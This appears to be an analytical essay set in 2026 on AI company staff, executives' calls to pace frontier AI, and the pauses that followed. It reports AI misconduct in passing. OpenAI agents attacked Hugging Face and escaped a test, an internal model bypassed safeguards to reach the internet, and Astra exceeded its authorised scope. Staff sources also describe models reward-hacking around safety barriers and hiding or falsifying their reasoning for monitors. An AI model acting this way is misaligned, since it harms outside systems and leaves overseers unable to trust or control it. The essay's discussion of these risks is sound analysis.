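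The signers wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary, but *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That made the letter easy to sign, and Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. The signers included Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In 2018, Google's staff demanded that their employer give something up, whereas these staff and their employers asked a third party to act.

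*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories at launch and listed 1,171 soon afterwards, an increase of about 3 per cent. Zvi's count of 1,224 is still only 8 per cent above the launch figure. Nearly everyone who signed did so before the public could see the list. If many colleagues had been waiting for others to go first, publication should have brought in more of them. But the organisers may have approached most of the willing people beforehand, so the small increase is only mild evidence against a chain reaction.

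The signers' share of the workforce depends on which employees are counted. Google alone has more than 180,000, most of whom do not build AI models. If 10,000 people at these companies worked on frontier AI, the signers would make up about 12 per cent of them, and if 20,000 did, about 6 per cent. Either share would exceed the 5 per cent of Google employees who swayed the company over Project Maven in 2018. But these signers did not have to oppose their managers, as the Maven signers did.

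### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

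Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
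2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. The plan did not require anyone to halt training.

Amodei's own staff may have influenced the timing of his essay. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* places it days after Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits one of them, Jacob Coxon, with bringing the worry into the mainstream by resigning. Their alarm isn't one of the two reasons Amodei gives, and he probably started on such a detailed plan before that week. Still,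 a chief executive can more easily call for a slowdown when his own researchers have just made the case in public.

Rivals answered within hours. Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that staff had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but suggested that research would probably not slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk's alternative would leave the main danger in place, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, not from a public product.

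People at Google DeepMind were also sympathetic. Its co-founder Shane Legg told the Financial Times that the proposal was worth considering, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Two of its researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticised a worrying decline in how openly OpenAI's Astra model showed its reasoning. They thought regulation might help, because competition gives companies less reason to keep their models' reasoning easy to read. But they also thought developers could keep building stronger models if they designed them to be transparent, so experts who share a worry may want different amounts of restraint.

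The governments needed for the second and third steps were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to keep China behind. The two countries did agree later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a small part of what the July signers had asked for.

### What staff told Axios in November

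By November some staff wanted much more than the letter had asked for. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

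The sources gave two technical reasons for restraint. First, developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for passing a test. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safety barriers. Second, researchers check models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

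It is impossible to tell from two dozen sources how many employees agree, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

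The sources also feared that executives would put profit first, and several staff thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the leaders' public essays unless staff doubted that the leaders would act on them. It also marks a change from July, when staff and executives signed the same text.

### The statements of 30 November

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he would let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous systems. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest model to help train its successors.

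Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how the company would know when to stop. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country and company. This matters for conditional pledges because, if Amodei thinks even a universal pause would be bad, no assurance about his rivals could persuade him to join one.

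Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), these limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had written in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would likely require something like worldwide surveillance.

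OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the words that really come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. Its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a 10 per cent chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models score lower. Companies could compare scores only if they tested models on the same text and split it into words in the same way. Perplexity may also miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, because that training teaches a model to complete tasks and doesn't necessarily improve its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests for reasons like this.

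Google's public position was different. Hassabis called in July for a US-led standards body to test frontier models for threats to national security, as TechNews reported in *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構* (2026). But Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced him as head of Google DeepMind in August. Kavukcuoglu promises in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* to keep people in charge of AI that improves itself, but he also calls a place at the frontier "priority zero". If Google keeps that priority, restraint at Anthropic and OpenAI would mostly change which company leads.

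### Why the companies paused

AI developers held back several times in the second half of 2026, which they had hardly ever done before.

| Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps its largest training run on hold, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra was extremely good at hacking |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | An internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet |
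| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, November | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, November | No single event |

All three of OpenAI's decisions came shortly after security incidents or bad test results. The staff letter also came before the decisions, but it didn't ask for anything like them, and most of its signers worked under the same managers before and after the incidents. Staff opinion may still have affected how managers responded, because employees ran the tests and investigated the break-ins. The evidence fits a weaker version of the critical-mass argument, in which worried staff make a company quicker to react once something has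 gone wrong.

OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", which counts against a purely commercial motive but doesn't rule one out, because another attack could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers. Regulation is a weaker explanation because no American law required any of these pauses, though executives could reasonably fear that further incidents would lead to such a law.

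Anthropic's delay is the most likely case of staff influence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei called the decision proactive. The Axios article can hardly have caused the delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already told Axios about it for that article. Private worry among staff could have caused it, but so could the leaders' own judgement. Democrats had also just won the midterm elections, which made safety laws more likely, and a company that wants to help write such laws benefits from being seen to follow them early.

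The delay has some substance. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and security, was transferring more than 100 others, and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

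Smaller research projects continued during the 14-day wait, so the company will recover part of the lost time. The wait is also less than a quarter of the legal minimum Amodei wants for everyone. He may be unwilling to accept the full delay alone, as one would expect of the head of a lab that fears its rivals will keep racing.

Outside evaluators have started work, but thezvi reports that they cannot see everything an employee can, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. In late November thezvi noted that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, two months after shelving 6.1, and that Google had released Gemini Neon. By the start of December no frontier developer had permanently stopped training or promised to do so by any date.

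### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics see the leaders' warnings as attempts at regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain companies end up serving them, for example by imposing costs that only large companies can afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of harming start-ups by encouraging state laws. Amodei replied that the California law his company had supported exempted businesses with annual revenue below $500 million.

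People who want strict regulation have made a related complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, in the largest share sale in history. A reputation for caution could help sell those shares, and so could warnings that AI is dangerously powerful, because they also advertise its power.

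Amodei's apparent sincerity does little to show whether his proposals are self-interested, since a sincere person can still prefer solutions that suit their company. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejects the commercial reading of an earlier Amodei essay because Amodei deals fairly with opposing arguments and admits where he could be wrong. It is more useful to ask whom each proposal would burden.

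Some of the proposals favour the leading companies. If everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he also wants limited exemptions from antitrust law so that companies can cooperate on safety. Companies that agree on how fast to improve their products act like a cartel, so such exemptions would need close supervision. Amodei also supports tighter limits on chip exports, which would mainly hurt Chinese competitors.

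Other proposals are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A 60-to-90-day wait would set the leader back most, because it would have to stop using the most useful model while companies behind it got time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

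The mixture suggests that self-interest influences which restraints the leaders propose but does not explain all of them. Self-interest also helps explain why none of them proposes a halt. Even the suspicion of self-interest weakens the critical-mass argument, because legislators who think insiders are protecting a market will give their warnings less weight.

### What gives staff power

AI companies need staff whose skills are scarce, and Amodei describes how Anthropic uses this to influence its rivals. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such messages, rivals almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a few job candidates can influence a whole industry without most of its researchers having to act.

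Thezvi likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care about, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. The pressure also works only for practices that a company can adopt while still developing frontier AI, because a researcher who turns down every frontier developer can't reward one of them by joining it.

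Staff can also threaten to leave. This worked at OpenAI because nearly everyone was prepared to move together. A similar threat in favour of restraint would be harder to organise. The obvious new employers are other frontier developers, and a large group of researchers would help whichever one hired them go faster. Smaller demands are easier to win, as OpenAI's staff found when they protested against Brockman's political donation.

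Inside knowledge may be staff's strongest source of power, because it can bring in outsiders with authority over the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Democrats in Congress responded quickly to the Axios report. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. This gives a few dozen informed staff a route to lawmakers, though two politicians' statements are far from a vote.

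### What weakens it

AI company staff receive much of their pay in shares. In 2023 the prospect of selling them gave OpenAI's employees a reason to keep the company going at full speed, and it would give staff today a reason to oppose a long halt. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, which makes his warning more credible and also suggests why few people copied him. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time on the morning of the Axios report, although the whole market had been falling. They rose more than 10 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors apparently did not consider a six-week delay a serious loss, but they would probably react differently to an open-ended halt.

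Confidentiality is another obstacle. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after journalists exposed it. California's 2025 law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it does not let them publish whatever they know. Mills's sources spoke anonymously, so their colleagues still could not tell who agreed with them, and the report created less common knowledge than a signed letter would have.

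Worried people are also the most likely to leave, so a lab can become less cautious without any researcher becoming less worried. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would support stopping, a third of these supporters leave each year, and one in ten of their replacements shares their view. If nobody else leaves or changes their mind, the number of supporters falls from 30 to 21 after one year, about 15 after two and 10 after three.

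Leaving also has benefits because former employees can speak more freely, but they often continue the same work elsewhere. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, saying that the company had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, which strengthened safety research there and weakened it at OpenAI. He signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee.

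AI may soon replace some of the people who object. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If half of the researchers went on strike and the agents could carry on without them, the lab would lose only an eighth of its total working days. If the agents still needed people to direct and check their work, the loss could approach half. The figure is probably between the two for now, because a day of an agent's work is less productive than a day of a good researcher's. The loss will shrink as the agents need less direction, so staff who intend to use their power to slow AI development will have less power each year they wait.
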